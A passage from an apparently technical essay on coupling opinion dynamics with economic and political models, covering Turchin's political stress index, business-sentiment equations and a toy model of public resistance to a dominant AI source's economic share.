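- competition within the elite, which rises when elite incomes fall or when there are more members of the elite for each government position
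- weakness of the state, which is public debt relative to output, multiplied by public distrust of the state

Distrust is an aggregate of individual attitudes, but it enters as an input, with no rule for how people come to distrust the state. The multiplication is also a strong assumption, because it means that doubling distrust always doubles the index, whatever the level of wages, and that distrust has no effect in a state without debt.

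Culture appears again in Turchin's equation for wages:

$$\text{wage}\ \propto\ \Big(\frac{\text{output}}{\text{population}}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big(\frac{\text{labour demand}}{\text{labour supply}}\Big)^{\beta}\,C^{\gamma}.$$

The factor $C$ combines coercion, political power and social norms. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were equal, $C$ would have to double to keep wages constant after AI halved the demand for labour. Turchin calls the formula "admittedly phenomenological" and chose it partly because taking logarithms turns it into a sum, which suits regression.

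Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) applied the index to Poland in *Political Stress Index of Poland*. They found little stress in the present day, while a version with a simulated elite agreed well with the fall of communism when they applied it to partial historical data. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, revisited a prediction that instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe. A prediction that instability will grow can't show whether distrust belongs in the formula, because falling wages and competition within the elite also predict more instability. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* argues that Turchin's approach is too general to falsify. That seems too harsh for the index, which gives numbers that can be wrong, but reasonable for a factor as broad as $C$.

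Turchin's models of radicalization are closer to an opinion model. They treat radical views as contagious, so people who meet radicals may become radicals themselves, and radicals may later tire of conflict and become moderates. If each radical would convert 0.3 people a year in a population with no firm views, and radicals become moderates at a rate of 0.1 a year, radicalization spreads as long as more than a third of people remain open to it. This is again a mean-field approximation, so clustering and unequal contacts can cause the same errors as in the epidemic models. *Multipath Forecasting* (Turchin, 2021) fits and tests a computational model on US history from the early nineteenth to the late twentieth century, then uses it to forecast instability after 2020 and compare policies.

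### Sentiment in macroeconomic models

Economists have a cultural variable that does come from individuals. The physicists Wolfgang Weidlich and Günter Haag developed the approach for sociology, Thomas Lux brought it to financial markets, and Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff use it to model business confidence. Each firm is either optimistic or pessimistic, and the sentiment index $x$ is the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists. Pessimists become optimists at rate $\nu e^{U}$ and optimists become pessimists at rate $\nu e^{-U}$, which gives

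$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\nu\big[(1-x)e^{U}-(1+x)e^{-U}\big],\qquad U=\phi_1x+\phi_2y.$$

Here $\phi_1$ is the strength of herding, $y$ is the state of the economy relative to normal, and $\phi_2$ is the effect of the economy on mood. The equation is exact for a very large number of firms that all respond to the average mood, because $x$ and $y$ then determine every firm's rates. Sentiment settles at $x=\tanh U$, as in the earlier conformity model.

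The economy responds in turn, because optimistic firms invest more. Suppose output adjusts quickly, so that $y=\theta x$. Neutral sentiment is then stable only if $\phi_1+\phi_2\theta$ is below 1. With $\phi_1=0.7$ and $\phi_2\theta=0.4$, neither herding nor the economic feedback could sustain a mood by itself, but together they produce stable optimism at $x=0.50$ and stable pessimism at $x=-0.50$. Someone who tested the opinion model and the economic model separately would not find either state.

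This coupling is convincing partly because the economic model, the opinion model and the data use nearly the same quantity. Firms' investment plausibly depends on average confidence, the opinion equation predicts average confidence, and business surveys publish almost the same number, the balance of positive and negative answers. Models of disempowerment do not yet have a quantity that connects all three as well. The sentiment model still assumes that every firm observes the same average, so it would fail for two camps that each respond only to their own members.

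### Which aggregate each module responds to

Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways people can influence the economy and the state. Each depends on a different feature of the same population.

The result of a vote depends on how many people hold an opinion, but the opinion's effect on markets depends on how much those people spend. Suppose the 20% of people who support AI do half of all consumer spending, and everybody else opposes it. Support is 20% in a referendum but 50% when weighted by spending. If automation then cuts the opponents' share of spending from 50% to 10%, spending-weighted support rises to 90% without anyone changing their mind, and a boycott by the opponents would be a fifth as strong. This effect could be large, since consumer spending is about 70% of US output and labour receives about 60%, according to Kulveit and colleagues. To represent it, the economic equation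 has to weight opinion by income, which the economic module determines.

How easily opponents of AI can organise depends on whether they know one another. If 30% of people oppose AI and the population is well mixed, 30% of an opponent's contacts are also opponents. If only 10% of links are active, meaning that they connect people who disagree, that share rises to 83%, assuming that people on both sides have the same average number of contacts. A referendum would have the same result in both cases, but a protest would be much easier to start in the second. The density of active links captures this difference. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest, so the political equation may need a separate factor for how much organised opposition can achieve.

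Tolerance of automation depends on the extremes of opinion, because strikes and refusals to cooperate probably come mostly from people who object strongly. In the earlier Beta distributions with an average opinion of zero, 3% of people have opinions below −0.8 when $q=0.5$, and 31% do when $q=4$. An equation for strikes that contained only the average would give the same result for both workforces.

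None of these needs a new cultural equation, because the earlier media module already tracks the mean and variance. Under the Beta assumption, these two variables determine both average support and the share of strong opponents, so the economic and political equations can use different functions of them.

### A toy model of resistance to an AI source

A toy model shows how much the choice of aggregate can matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let $s$ be the share of the economy controlled by the companies behind a dominant AI source, and let $R$ be society's resistance:

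$$\frac{ds}{dt}=s\,\big[(1-s)-R\big].$$

People adopt the source's opinion at rate $4s+0.2$, because a richer source has more reach and some people change their minds spontaneously. They abandon it at rate 0.8. If opinion settles much faster than the economy changes, the share who agree with the source is

$$x=\frac{4s+0.2}{4s+1}.$$

This gives 20% agreement when the source has no economic share and 78% at $s=0.65$.

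Suppose first that resistance comes from votes and boycotts and is proportional to the share of people who disagree, $R=1.5625\,(1-x)$. At $s=0$, resistance is 1.25, which exceeds the source's growth rate of 1, so a very small source dies out. But as the source grows, more people agree with it and resistance falls. Setting the bracket to zero gives $4s^2-3s+0.25=0$, with solutions $s=0.095$ and $s=0.65$. A source that starts below 0.095 disappears, while one that starts above it grows to 0.65.

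Suppose instead that resistance is proportional to diversity, $R=3.906\times2x(1-x)$. The factor 3.906 again makes resistance 1.25 at $s=0$. Diversity rises as agreement goes from 20% to 50%, so resistance increases as the source grows. Resistance never falls below 1.05, and the source dies out from any starting share.

The result also depends on when the modeller matches the two versions. With data from a society where the source already held 65% of the economy, the factor for diversity would instead be about 1.0. Resistance would then be too weak to stop a small source, which would always grow to 0.65.

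Disagreement might also reduce resistance by blocking legislation. One way to represent this is $R=2.298\,(1-x)\,[1-2x(1-x)]$, which again starts at 1.25. The threshold falls from 0.095 to about 0.03 because even a small source divides the public enough to weaken its response.

| Resistance depends on | Final share if $s$ starts at 0.05 | Final share if $s$ starts at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who disagree | 0 | 0.65 |
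| Diversity, matched at $s=0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity, matched at $s=0.65$ | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Share who disagree, weakened by deadlock | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The individuals follow the same rules in every row. With two opinions, the variance and Esteban and Ray's polarization measure with $\alpha=1$ both equal $4x(1-x)$, which is proportional to diversity, so replacing diversity with either one would change nothing.

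Data could distinguish the two versions. A rise in agreement with the source from 20% to 50% would reduce resistance by 38% if resistance depends on the share who disagree, but increase it by 56% if resistance depends on diversity. A rise from 50% to 80% would be much less informative, because resistance would fall in both cases. The best evidence would come from places where support for AI is growing from a low level.

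### Testing a coupling

The most direct test is to put the full agent-based model inside the loop. The modeller simulates individuals for a short time, computes resistance from their opinions, updates the economy, and feeds the new economic share back into the simulation. Kolb and colleagues tested their nine-equation model of clean and dirty investment this way. Comparing the models while holding the economy fixed is not enough, because a small error in opinion can change the outcome of the full loop.

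For example, suppose that in the toy model the source reaches half the population at rate $8s$ and the other half not at all, and people influence only others in their own half. Average reach is still $4s$. At $s=0.1$, 38% of people agree with the source, compared with 43% in the reduced model, an error a modeller might accept. But with resistance proportional to the share who disagree, the bracket is now zero only if $8s^2-2s+0.25=0$, which has no real solution. The source therefore dies out from any starting share, including those from which the reduced model predicts growth to 0.65.

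Another test is to run the coupled model with several aggregates, each matched to the same observation, and then repeat this for other observations. If the forecasts agree, the choice of aggregate doesn't matter for that question. If they disagree as widely as in the table, the modeller should report the disagreement as part of the result.

Fitting the coupling to data is harder. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* uses neural networks and about 4,400 yearly changes in democracy, inequality and income per head to estimate the average change that follows each combination of these variables and the random variation around it. In poor and middle-income countries, the average change leads towards moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. In rich countries, it leads towards either high or low democracy, with an unstable region in between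 where random changes are especially large. A political module with a single steady state would therefore fit rich countries badly.

This analysis has no cultural variable, but a modeller could add one, such as Mehlhaff's polarization estimates. If polarization improved forecasts for countries left out of the fitting, and average opinion did not, that would favour using polarization in the political equation. It would not prove that polarization causes changes in democracy, since polarization might simply respond to the economy sooner than democracy does.

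The method also assumes that the present values of the variables contain all the relevant history, and that countries with the same values follow the same rules. Each country has only one history, so the second assumption is hard to check. The rules can also change over time. In the paper's separate analysis of English books since 1850, words associated with rationality became more common until about 1980 and then less common, while emotional words did the opposite. The fitted equations had to include the calendar year to describe this reversal. An equation without it, fitted only to the earlier period, would probably have predicted that the old trends would continue.

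AI could change the rules in a similar way, and the paper offers a method for detecting unusual changes. The method scores each country's yearly change by how improbable it is under the fitted equations. These scores rose around the financial crisis of 2009 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. But the paper notes that they can miss a large departure made up of individually plausible steps. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through steps like these.
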